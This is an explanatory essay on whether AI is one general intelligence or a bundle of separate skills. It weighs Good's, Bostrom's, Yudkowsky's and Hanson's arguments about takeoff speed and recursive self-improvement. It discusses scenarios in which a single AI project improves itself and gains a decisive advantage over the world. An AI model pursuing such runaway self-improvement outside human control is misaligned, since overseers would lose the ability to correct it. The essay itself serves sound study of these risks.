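# Whether AI is one growing intelligence or a bundle of separate skills, and what that means for an intelligence explosion

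## The intelligence explosion argument and its assumption about intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, self-sustaining process in which people build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can improve AI systems, the improved systems make the next improvements sooner, and machine ability moves far beyond human ability. The idea dates from around 1960, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued ever since about how fast the process would run and what might stop it. They disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. Many versions of the argument treat it as a single quantity that a machine can increase and then use to increase it further. Critics answer that the word covers many skills, and that a machine may get better at one without getting better at the others.

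### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the standard version in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From there the argument takes four steps:

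1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Each successor can do the same, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 do not assume that intelligence is a single quantity. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, and a machine could satisfy it with a thousand unrelated programs, one for each activity, including design. The assumption enters with the word "better" in step 3. The new machine has to be better at designing machines for the chain to continue, and better at everything else too for humans to fall behind in every activity. These are the same requirement if intelligence is one quantity. If it is a list of separate skills, a good designer improves the skills it works on, and we need a separate argument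 that the others will improve too.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) more plainly put lizards, babies and Newton on a single scale, and assumed that spending more would move a machine up it. He supposed that engineers might begin with a machine whose untrained potential matched a small lizard's. A machine that matched a human baby would cost many times more, and spending a small percentage on top of that would buy "the baby Newton and better". The engineers would teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

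In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) concedes that his argument for an intelligence explosion depends on there being such a thing as intelligence and on our being able to compare it between systems. It also depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether an explosion follows depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

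One can therefore reject the intelligence explosion without taking a position on whether AI is a bundle of separate skills. Thorstad does this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He reads Good as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence, grants the concept for the sake of argument, and disputes the assumed growth rates.

### Bostrom's equation and the speed of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most widely used vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "takeoff" to mean the period from when a machine matches an ordinary adult with access to a developed country's information and tools to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last.

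| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try policies one after another, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing systems to the problem, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they had prepared in advance |

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he does not exclude the slow one. His reasoning uses a simple relation:

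rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whether it comes from the system itself, the project that owns it or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose a system's builders apply 20 units of effort a year, and each additional point on some scale of intelligence takes 4 units. The system gains 5 points a year. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would raise the gain to 10 points a year.

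The two terms worked against each other in the computer-chip industry. Thorstad reports that chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, from 1971 to 2014 while their research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Recalcitrance rose, and the industry kept its pace steady by putting in more and more effort.

Now suppose the system takes over the work from its builders, supplying as many units of effort a year as it has points. If it starts at 100 points and recalcitrance stays at 4, it gains 25 points in the first year, about 31 in the second and 39 in the third. This growth is compound, and the system's points double roughly every three years. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the system keeps gaining 25 points a year. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster than compound because the percentage gain rises each year.

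Bostrom considers a case in which the system becomes easier to improve (falling recalcitrance). Constant outside effort doubles its capacity every 18 months until the crossover, when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just under 18 months after the crossover, capacity has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the formula goes to infinity. He offers these figures only as illustration, since physical limits would intervene before then.

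The curve bends upwards because the effort improves the same quantity that supplies it. If intelligence is a bundle, the left side of the relation is a list of skills, while the right side contains only those that help to design AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives an example of how weak the feedback can then be. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, but its employees spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company as a whole speeds up by 0.05 per cent.

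### Does the argument need a single quantity?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized him for treating intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". This is too harsh. Bostrom calls his relation "merely qualitative" until someone can say how to quantify its terms, and he explains in an endnote that he draws ability along one dimension "to keep the drawing simple". He notes that one could instead record how good a system is at each of many kinds of mental task.

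The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long defended the explosion argument, answered Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply quotes Bostrom's own warning about single scores, that an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might be "a bundle of special-purpose algorithms" that solves test questions brilliantly and does little else. More importantly, it borrows Chalmers's version of the argument, which doesn't use the word "intelligence".

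That version requires two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with even more. H is a capacity we care about for other reasons, such as the ability to do science. If people can build a machine that exceeds them in G, and if H increases with G, then both explode. Programming ability is his candidate for G, and various kinds of reasoning are candidates for H.

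MIRI finds this formulation more plausible than Bostrom's. It replaces the single quantity with a correlation, but that correlation still has to be shown to hold, and Chalmers himself calls its extent a substantive open question. His condition also requires only that a system with enough G can reach any given level of H. It doesn't limit how much G that takes, or how long. Programming ability could improve rapidly for decades while skill at chemistry or negotiation improved slowly, and the condition would still be true. MIRI lists as one of its own open questions whether other abilities would improve along with the exploding one or lag far behind.

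Two more terms help make the question testable. Transfer is the improvement in one skill that comes from training on another. If transfer is strong, training a model on programming also improves its chemistry. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon in programming succeeds at about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours. The same model might have a horizon of only five minutes on another kind of task, so a set of time horizons is one way to describe a skill profile.

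### Three claims that "intelligence is a bundle" can make

People who call intelligence a bundle of skills may mean that the mind is made up of different mechanisms, that each skill improves only through separate effort, or that scores on different tests are not correlated. These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

Suppose a firm sells software that translates documents, plays chess and plans delivery routes, using three programs with no code in common. A faster chip improves all three, so one purchase raises every score, and the scores rise together from each year's product to the next. Skills with separate mechanisms therefore don't have to be improved separately, and their scores don't have to rise independently.

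Suppose instead that one neural network, a program that learns from examples, does all three jobs by the same mechanism. Training it on chess doesn't improve its translation, so the firm must pay to train it for each job separately. If the firm raises all three budgets by the same proportion every year, the scores still rise together, so only the claim about separate effort is true.

Finally, suppose the firm discovers that enlarging this network improves all three skills at once. It sells every customer a network of the same size, with a dial that shifts capacity towards one skill at the expense of the others. Among the customers' copies, those that are strong at chess tend to be weak at translation. A researcher who tested only those copies might conclude that the skills are unrelated, even though the same mechanism produces all three and enlarging the network would improve them all.

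For an intelligence explosion, it matters most whether each skill needs separate effort to improve, because recalcitrance is the difficulty of turning effort into improvement. A mind made of many parts is not an obstacle in itself. Bostrom writes that specialised neural machinery seems to support vision, language and social cognition in humans. He also counts modules among the advantages of a machine, which might acquire special ones for engineering or business strategy. Modules are parts that each do one kind of mental work and that designers can improve separately. He still expects an explosive takeoff. Test scores are less direct evidence than they seem, because they may rise together through a common ability or only because the budgets for improving each skill rose at the same time.

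### A faster world or one runaway project

The conclusion that AI progress as a whole will accelerate is also different from the conclusion that there will be a local explosion, in which a single small project outgrows the rest of the world. Bostrom treats the speed of takeoff and the number of leading powers as separate questions, but writers often conflate the two conclusions.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) distinguished three possibilities using a factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the paper, k measures how much further gain in intelligence each gain produces. If k is below one, each round of improvement yields less than the last and the process fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the entire economy, which he called "combustion", and no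 single system matters much beside the billions of people and other machines at work. If k is far above one, the first system that can improve itself effectively rewrites its software or acquires more hardware, and pulls far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky attributes something like the combustion view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. Growth would be much faster than it is now, but nobody in particular would be in charge. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Hanson disagreed with Bostrom's book about whether a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world.

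A local explosion is also possible if the takeoff lasts a year rather than hours or days. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with the leading project six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader would then reach strong superintelligence three months before the rival reached the crossover. A six-month lead is plausible, since Bostrom puts the gap between the leader and the next country at one to sixty months for six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher.

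If skills do need separate effort, that probably weakens the case for a local explosion more than the case for a general acceleration. A small project would have to do the work of many specialised fields itself, whereas in a general acceleration each field could use AI to speed up its own work.

### Three views

On the central-capability view, one mechanism underlies performance on nearly all mental tasks, so a machine that improves this mechanism in itself gets better at nearly all of them at once, including AI research. On the bundle view, developers must improve abilities largely one by one, so progress is slower and comes from many places, and no small project gets far ahead of the others. On the research-first view, intelligence may well be a bundle, but skill at AI research can produce the other skills. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes such a sequence,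 in which explosive progress begins in machine-learning research and then broadens to robotics and the rest of science.

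## The view that one central capability drives the rest

Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this view. In the 2013 paper that introduced his factor k, he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a game towards winning positions, even against Garry Kasparov, but it doesn't meet the cross-domain part of the definition because it only played chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, whereas a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also produces designs of every kind, but human engineers are more efficient because they work faster and with far less computation.

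A thousand specialised programs could together meet this definition, so it doesn't settle whether one mechanism produces intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks something close to one mechanism does. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reproduces the transcript of a debate they held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson compared intelligence to New York City, which is a good city because of thousands of small things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. He guessed that AI researchers still needed about ten insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted this was an impression from reading widely in cognitive science.

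If many skills share a mechanism, improving it improves all of them. Yudkowsky (2013) compares this to a company that can pay $1 million for an innovation that makes all its processes 1 per cent better. The innovation is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million and an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion, because the larger company has far more to improve. Similarly, developers gain more from improving a mechanism when a thousand skills depend on it. AI research is one of those skills, so the system also gets better at finding the next improvement.

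### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The central unknown is how much better the system gets, which Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The system uses mental work to obtain more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. These let it do more mental work, which it can reinvest in the same way. Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns can be large comes from human evolution.

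Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and additional thinking brought the animal little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, for instance to the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, much as people may spend more on light in total when lighting becomes cheaper. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each further improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before.

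Natural selection exerted a fairly steady external pressure on hominid brains. An AI that redesigns itself would get better at redesign as it improves, so it would make the same gains at increasing speed. Yudkowsky therefore expects most self-improving systems either to stall without outside help or to accelerate sharply.

This is decent evidence that returns didn't collapse on the way to human intelligence, although Yudkowsky concedes that it gives very little information about their size. It is much weaker evidence for a central capability. Natural selection acts on the whole genome at once, so it could have improved fifty separate parts of the brain in parallel and left the same fossil record.

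Yudkowsky also argues that one better mind can be worth more than many ordinary ones. In 1999 Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, which chose each move by vote. The team played far better than its strongest members could have individually, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Similarly, four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human, though they have about as much brain between them. Chess may exaggerate the effect, since players can't easily divide the choice of a single move among themselves, whereas scientists routinely divide their work.

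Even on this view, the system that starts the explosion may be better at some skills than others. Yudkowsky thinks Good was wrong to require a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that matched the mathematician John von Neumann at computer science, but worked faster and on more problems at once, should be enough if an explosion is possible at all. It could still be poor at charming people. Yudkowsky's median guess is that a much less capable machine would be enough.

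### Six reasons from the 2011 debate

The motion debated at Jane Street was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson's blog post about the debate, *Debating Yudkowsky* (Overcoming Bias), lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of minds remain undiscovered. Architecture means the overall design of a thinking system, as opposed to its content, the facts and routines it has picked up. Because the motion was about a local explosion, some of Hanson's replies count against a single runaway project but do little to weaken the idea of a central capability.

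Yudkowsky's first reason was the general factor in human test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which could mean that one mechanism serves them all. Hanson replied that the correlation has other possible causes. People who are clever in one way may have children with people who are clever in another, skills may support one another, or all mental tasks may draw on some shared resource in brain chemistry. He sees little reason to think that people with high IQs have a mental component that others lack. Yudkowsky's own argument from biology supports Hanson on this point. If a complex mechanism needed ten genes, each with a frequency of 50 per cent, only about 0.1 per cent of people would have the complete set, so healthy people must all have much the same machinery. Yudkowsky called the general factor "pretty weak evidence". But a shared resource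 of the kind Hanson suggests would still be a central capability of a kind, because a designer who could increase it in a machine would improve every skill that draws on it.

Yudkowsky's next reason was that people reason badly. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that every even-numbered card has a vowel on its back. They often choose wrongly. Yudkowsky takes failures like this as evidence that a machine could have a much better design. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that people's biases may do little harm in ordinary decisions. Cheaper computing would make minds more reliable without any new architecture. None of this rules out minds far better than ours, so Yudkowsky is probably right that there is room for improvement. But the failures don't show that a single improvement would fix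 them all. Yudkowsky spoke of a hundred different ways in which the brain malfunctions in experiments, and each might need its own repair.

Yudkowsky's strongest argument is human dominance over chimpanzees. The two species have almost the same brain areas and split about five million years ago, which he considers too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. If intelligence came in separate pieces, he asked, why weren't there "twenty different species that got good at doing different things"? Hanson credits culture for human dominance. He argues that language let humans pass on precise knowledge, and that free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for it. In his account, culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, after which knowledge accumulates.

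This reply explains the gap without a large difference in architecture. It also raises the possibility that humans made a gain that no machine can repeat, which Yudkowsky takes seriously in his paper. He accepts that humans may have crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but doubts that such a young species is already 99 per cent of the way over it. For example, AIs could copy whole skills from one another, which people can't. He admits that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter. Hanson's explanation also poses a problem for the bundle view, because learning from others is a fairly general ability and it made humans better at everything from hunting to physics.

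Yudkowsky then pointed out that chimpanzees can't do science even if people raise them. An ape called Kanzi learned a good deal by watching researchers teach his mother, but never became a scientist. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't work at the top levels of society either, and that nobody has reason to think they lack some special architecture. He added that chimpanzees are clever enough for many simpler jobs but, like most animals, won't take orders. That explains why laboratories don't employ chimpanzees as assistants, but not why no chimpanzee makes discoveries. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson answered only that many roles in a laboratory don't require much intelligence. His comparison with human IQ is better, since it shows that a mind can be incapable of science without missing a component. In any case, Yudkowsky's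 point about science adds little independent evidence, because it compares the same two species again.

Yudkowsky also gave the example of science, which he called a "core trick" because chemists and biologists both use the experimental method, and each field developed its specialised skills afterwards. Hanson replied that science needed enough people in communication with one another, that people had probably tried something similar before on too small a scale, and that people's brains didn't change. All this may be true, and it counts against a lone machine in a basement, but not against the claim that one method can serve many fields. Even with the method, though, chemists and biologists spent centuries collecting the facts of their own subjects.

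Finally, Yudkowsky said that AI researchers concentrated on architecture and took little content from one another, much as species share genes only among their own members. Hanson replied that this was true of a small community working on general AI, but that most researchers collected small insights. He added that academics avoid large joint projects because it is hard to publish minor changes to a big system. Hanson's argument is stronger, since what researchers choose to work on is poor evidence of what works. Yudkowsky later conceded in part, taking a widely distributed takeoff more seriously because the developers of open-source chess programs had made faster progress by sharing their improvements.

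Both men were partly right about content. Hanson insisted that a powerful mind must contain a great deal of it, and today's language models do. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could absorb it from the internet, and these models acquired theirs largely that way. Several companies did this at around the same time, which fits Hanson's picture of many competitors better than Yudkowsky's picture of one project far ahead.

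### One learner and many learned skills

Much of what survives Hanson's replies is about how a mind acquires skills. Culture and the experimental method are both general ways of learning, but neither makes anyone good at chemistry without chemical knowledge. The blog post *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* helps separate a general way of learning from a general way of performing. It defines general intelligence as compact if there are general methods for solving real-world problems that aren't collections of many narrow optimisers, which are methods that each work on one kind of problem.

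If intelligence is compact, better prediction in one field reliably brings better prediction in others. The post's author therefore expects a considerably faster takeoff than if intelligence is an ensemble, where a system has to learn each field separately. A short definition isn't enough to make an intelligence compact. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes, has a brief mathematical definition, but the author doesn't count it as compact.

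The author leans towards the ensemble view, largely because of the human brain. Damage to one region can leave adults unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, so even vision doesn't seem to rely on one general method. But in people born blind, the visual cortex is used for other tasks, such as reading Braille, which suggests that parts of the brain can learn functions they didn't evolve for. The author concludes that the brain builds narrow optimisers as it needs them, for tasks such as chess, typing or playing the piano.

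The no-free-lunch theorems also seem to count against compact intelligence, but they don't rule it out. They state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so none can be the best in general. Yudkowsky and others answer that the real world presents only some of these problems, and that these share a structure which a general method can exploit. Their answer doesn't establish how much structure the problems share.

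A commenter on the post thinks that a system able to build its own specialised parts belongs in a separate category because, although it uses a different process for each kind of task, improving how it builds those processes would help with all of them. The author replies that such an improvement mostly helps the system learn new fields faster, and doesn't make it more accurate in the fields it already knows. If a system takes 30 days to learn a skill and its designers halve that time, it can learn about 24 new skills in a year instead of 12. Its existing skills stay the same, though it could use some of the year to relearn them better.

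*A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) records that staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as significant as deep learning, would let researchers match or exceed human intelligence in crucial ways. They doubted that such insights would directly improve an AI's performance in many areas, and found it more plausible that the insights would let the AI learn very quickly how to improve. In that case, the finished AI might be very complicated, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced the complexity.

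Hanson objected that the brain appears to have many modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less the whole gains from improving any one of them. If a task passes through fifty modules that take equal time, doubling the speed of one shortens the task by 1 per cent. This is a good argument against expecting one insight to improve everything directly. It is weaker against a general learner, because a few methods may have built a mind with many parts. Yudkowsky noted in the debate that evolution, a single simple algorithm, produced the whole human brain.

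Evolution also took billions of years to do it. A simple, general learning method can still be slow, or need a lot of separate experience for every skill. So Open Philanthropy's version depends on how quickly the learner learns, and on how much it can reuse what it learns for one skill in another.

### The argument from general methods

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people can believe in an intelligence explosion without believing in a pure essence of intelligence. He compares intelligence to strength, which is a useful concept because people who can lift heavier weights also tend to have a stronger grip and win more fights. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother in all these ways, even if it is unclear whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Alexander reports that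 verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is close to the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands.

He then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become even stronger, which is a "strength explosion" that doesn't require anything mysterious about the nature of strength.

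Alexander's steroid example is a good answer to critics who say that "intelligence" is too vague to explode. It doesn't show that raising one mental ability raises the others, since scores can rise together without a common ability behind them. Steroids act on muscles throughout the body, so the example assumes a shared cause. Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and says that whether it will happen is a separate question.

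His argument from the history of AI is stronger because it concerns what causes abilities to improve. For years, many researchers thought AI needed expert knowledge of each task, with linguists working on language and neuroscientists on robot vision. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that such designs keep losing to general methods with more computing power and data. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. OpenAI went further by training large networks on enormous amounts of text. Its model GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT.

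This approach should have failed if every skill needed its own method, so its success is the best evidence here against the strict form of the bundle view. But Alexander's recipe includes training data as well as size, and a general method may still need different data for each skill. Developers would then still have to collect data or build a practice environment for each skill separately.

More recently, some developers have expressed the central-capability view through a single measurement, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team behind that 2025 model treats pretraining as compression, reasoning that a model that predicts unseen text well has found structure in the world and can represent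 it briefly. Small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what the model can do, so the team prefers loss to tests of particular tasks as its core measure. The research group Epoch AI also gives each model a single number, but uses a capability index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55 in March 2026.

A single number doesn't prove that a single ability lies behind it. Loss is an average over a vast range of text, so two models with the same loss could be good at different things. One could also calculate an index from unrelated skills. The GPT-4.5 team's practice is better evidence than the measurement. If developers can improve programming and chemistry by working on general prediction, without training each separately, that is what we would expect from a central capability.

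## The view that intelligence is many separate skills

In 2014, Hanson returned to the argument in a blog reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had looked through a few dozen reviews and found only two that mentioned what he saw as the book's main problem, which was that it treated intelligence as something one project could invent. He compared intelligence to industry, which needed thousands of inventions and is run by thousands of people in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming, and that it would involve iron and coal, might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make everyone bow to him.

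### Hanson's argument against a local explosion

The reply contains an argument in six steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task.
2. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules.
3. Innovating across that range is just as broad, so a system that is much better at it needs much better versions of about as many modules.
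4. Improving that many modules takes far more innovation than a project of the size that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets can produce.
5. A small project can overtake the world only if it innovates faster than everyone else combined.
6. A local explosion is therefore very unlikely.

Step 1 doesn't establish Hanson's conclusion that there is "no one place to improve" intelligence, because a single change can raise an average of many things. For example, a better fuel could raise the average speed of a fleet of lorries, even though that speed depends on thousands of engines.

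The argument depends mostly on step 2. Hanson bases that step on the human brain, which he thinks evolution packed with well-tuned modules, and on seventy years of software, which also works by combining modules. Because software often breaks when its surroundings change, much of programmers' work is writing new modules that closely resemble old ones. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher, until about 1994, and had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

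Step 3 is the most doubtful. It assumes that an innovator has to improve part by part, but a better way of learning might improve hundreds of parts at once. Hanson answered that learning is a bundle too, so the project would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He offered little evidence for that answer, and later AI systems have undermined it more than any other part of his argument.

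### A faster world without a runaway leader

The argument compares one project's growth with everyone else's, so it puts no limit on how fast everyone can grow together. Suppose a project employs a thousandth of the world's software innovators and makes a thousandth of the improvements. If new AI tools make every innovator ten times as productive, the project improves software ten times as fast, but so does everyone else, and its share is still a thousandth. To pull ahead, it needs an advantage that others can't get. It could keep its tools secret, but Hanson pointed out that it would then lose the revenue it needs to grow.

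Hanson's forecast of a world economy that doubles within months, instead of every fifteen years as it does now, fits this argument. An economy that doubled every three months would be sixteen times as large after a year. Someone can therefore hold the bundle view and still expect the fastest growth in history. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blog post that disputes his views, quotes a 2023 summary in which he expected the transition to last about a decade and to come some time in the next few centuries.

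Such an acceleration doesn't require a machine that redesigns itself. In a comment on Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall described a feedback loop in which visible success in AI attracts investment, which produces better results and attracts more investment. Aviation, for example, had almost no funding before 1910, but by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes.

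Hanson's other reason for expecting no runaway leader is trade. He told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that a local explosion would require an AI that didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone, in any field, to reach its goals. During the Industrial Revolution, Europeans were better than others at producing innovations, but they still had to trade with people who were ahead of them in other areas, so the innovations spread. An AI with uneven skills would similarly depend on others for whatever it did badly.

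Hanson said that early humans were an exception, because other species could neither copy their innovations nor trade for them, which gave humans a decisive advantage. The comparison with Europe therefore works only as long as AI's rivals can copy or trade for its innovations, as eighteenth-century Asia could with Europe's and chimpanzees could not with ours. That seems likely if several companies have similar systems, and less likely if one company's AI is already far beyond everyone else's.

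### Why Hanson expects few powerful insights

Even if intelligence has thousands of parts, a project could win by finding one insight that improves most of them. In *Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of simulated human brains, Hanson compared this idea to a comic-book plot in which a lone genius builds a genius machine in a secret laboratory. In 2011, he had given five reasons on Overcoming Bias for thinking that such insights are rare.

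One argument for this view comes from research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Since intelligence covers almost every mental task, an insight that improved all of it would be an extreme exception. In the 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Hanson argued that a system with more modules gains less from improving any one of them. He also compared mental skills to industries. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but they were small compared with the world economy and didn't help it outcompete farms or shipping lines.

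In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson called this the question of how "lumpy" progress is. The most cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and the distribution is similar across fields. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have also risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. It is sensible to start by assuming that AI progress will be smooth too, but citations measure a paper's influence among researchers, not how much its idea improves a machine. AI systems might also help design their successors, which locomotives never did.

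Hanson also argued from human origins. He said that whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately increase the number of people the land could support, but only made that number grow faster. He said the same of farming and industry, and concluded that the important change each time was a better way to spread innovations. This helps his case against a lone machine, which has nobody to exchange innovations with. It helps less against the explosion argument in general, since that argument also predicts a change that raises only the growth rate.

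Hanson's other three reasons came from AI research. First, older researchers told him that new architectures nearly always rearrange old ones. Second, Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb and whose design Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from it that AI mainly lacked knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Third, Hanson thought most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He gave the example of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which combined many small contributions.

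The point about hardware has held up best, but it is a problem for the bundle view because better chips improve even skills that depend on separate modules. Hanson can accept this and keep his conclusion about local explosions, because rival projects can buy the same chips. His case against a runaway project is therefore much stronger than the case for slow progress that others might build on it.

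In *Age of Em*, Hanson also denied that the world has neglected very profitable research and that a few geniuses produce most progress. Either condition would make it easier for a small team to overtake the world. He also denied that intelligence is vastly more productive in research than in other work. When a reader objected that the studies Hanson cites are weaker than his flat assertions, Muehlhauser agreed.

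### Learning and competence

The engineer Eric Drexler (2024), in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, divides intelligence into learning and doing. People call children intelligent for what they can learn, and adults for what they can do. An adult with anterograde amnesia, a condition that prevents new memories from forming, may have great expertise but learn nothing more. Healthy people always combine learning with doing, but AI developers usually separate the two by training a model, testing it, and then releasing copies that do the work.

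Drexler therefore describes AI as a pool of resources for solving problems. Developers can connect a vision model to a program that steers a vehicle, run millions of copies of a model, and update it with data from everywhere. He thinks self-improvement seems exotic only if one imagines a machine operating on its own "self". In practice, AI research is "just a bunch of tasks", and AI performs more of them every year.

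Like the idea of a general learner that builds its own specialised skills, this distinction lets the central-capability view be right about learning and the bundle view be right about competence. Progress could still be fast, because AI that takes over the tasks of AI research can speed up that research even if no single machine improves itself. The distinction also doesn't rule out a local explosion, since one company could own the best pool of resources and keep it private. Drexler mainly argues against the idea that the gains must belong to a single agent with its own aims.

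### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

A related criticism is that the explosion argument seems to work only because it changes what it means by "intelligence." James Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, finds three meanings of the word in Bostrom's book: the whole range of things human minds can do, a position on a single scale, and a narrower skill at forecasting and choosing means to an end.

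Fodor argues that Bostrom needs the first meaning, a wide range of abilities, to show that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at building AI, since building AI is one of the things people do. Bostrom needs the single scale when he describes intelligence growing in proportion to itself. Fodor objects that a wide range of abilities gives the equation nothing definite to increase, and that a high score on one scale doesn't guarantee any talent for AI research. He thinks the narrow meaning doesn't help either, because a good planner might still be bad at persuading people or at science.

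Fodor is right that Bostrom's argument, like Good's, leaves a gap between better design and better everything else. But the first half of his dilemma is weaker than it looks. A reader replied to him that an AI could improve several variables at once, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a system scores 100 points in programming and 50 in designing experiments, and each skill gains a fifth of the other's score every year. The scores are 110 and 70 after one year, and 124 and 92 after two. The total grows by 20 per cent a year, even though the system has no single quantity called intelligence.

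The growth in this example depends on each skill helping to improve the other. If programming did nothing for experimental design, experimental design would stay at 50. Whether skills help one another in this way is a question of fact that careful definitions can't answer.

Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker continued the dispute about the word "intelligence" in 2026. Pinker (2026) writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that he has been publishing his scepticism about AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In a passage that Alexander (2026) quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker describes any intelligent system as a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and adds that observation and experiment limit what it can know. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing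 more philosophical than that. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would learn to do sums such as adding one trophy to two, which GPT-4 then did easily.

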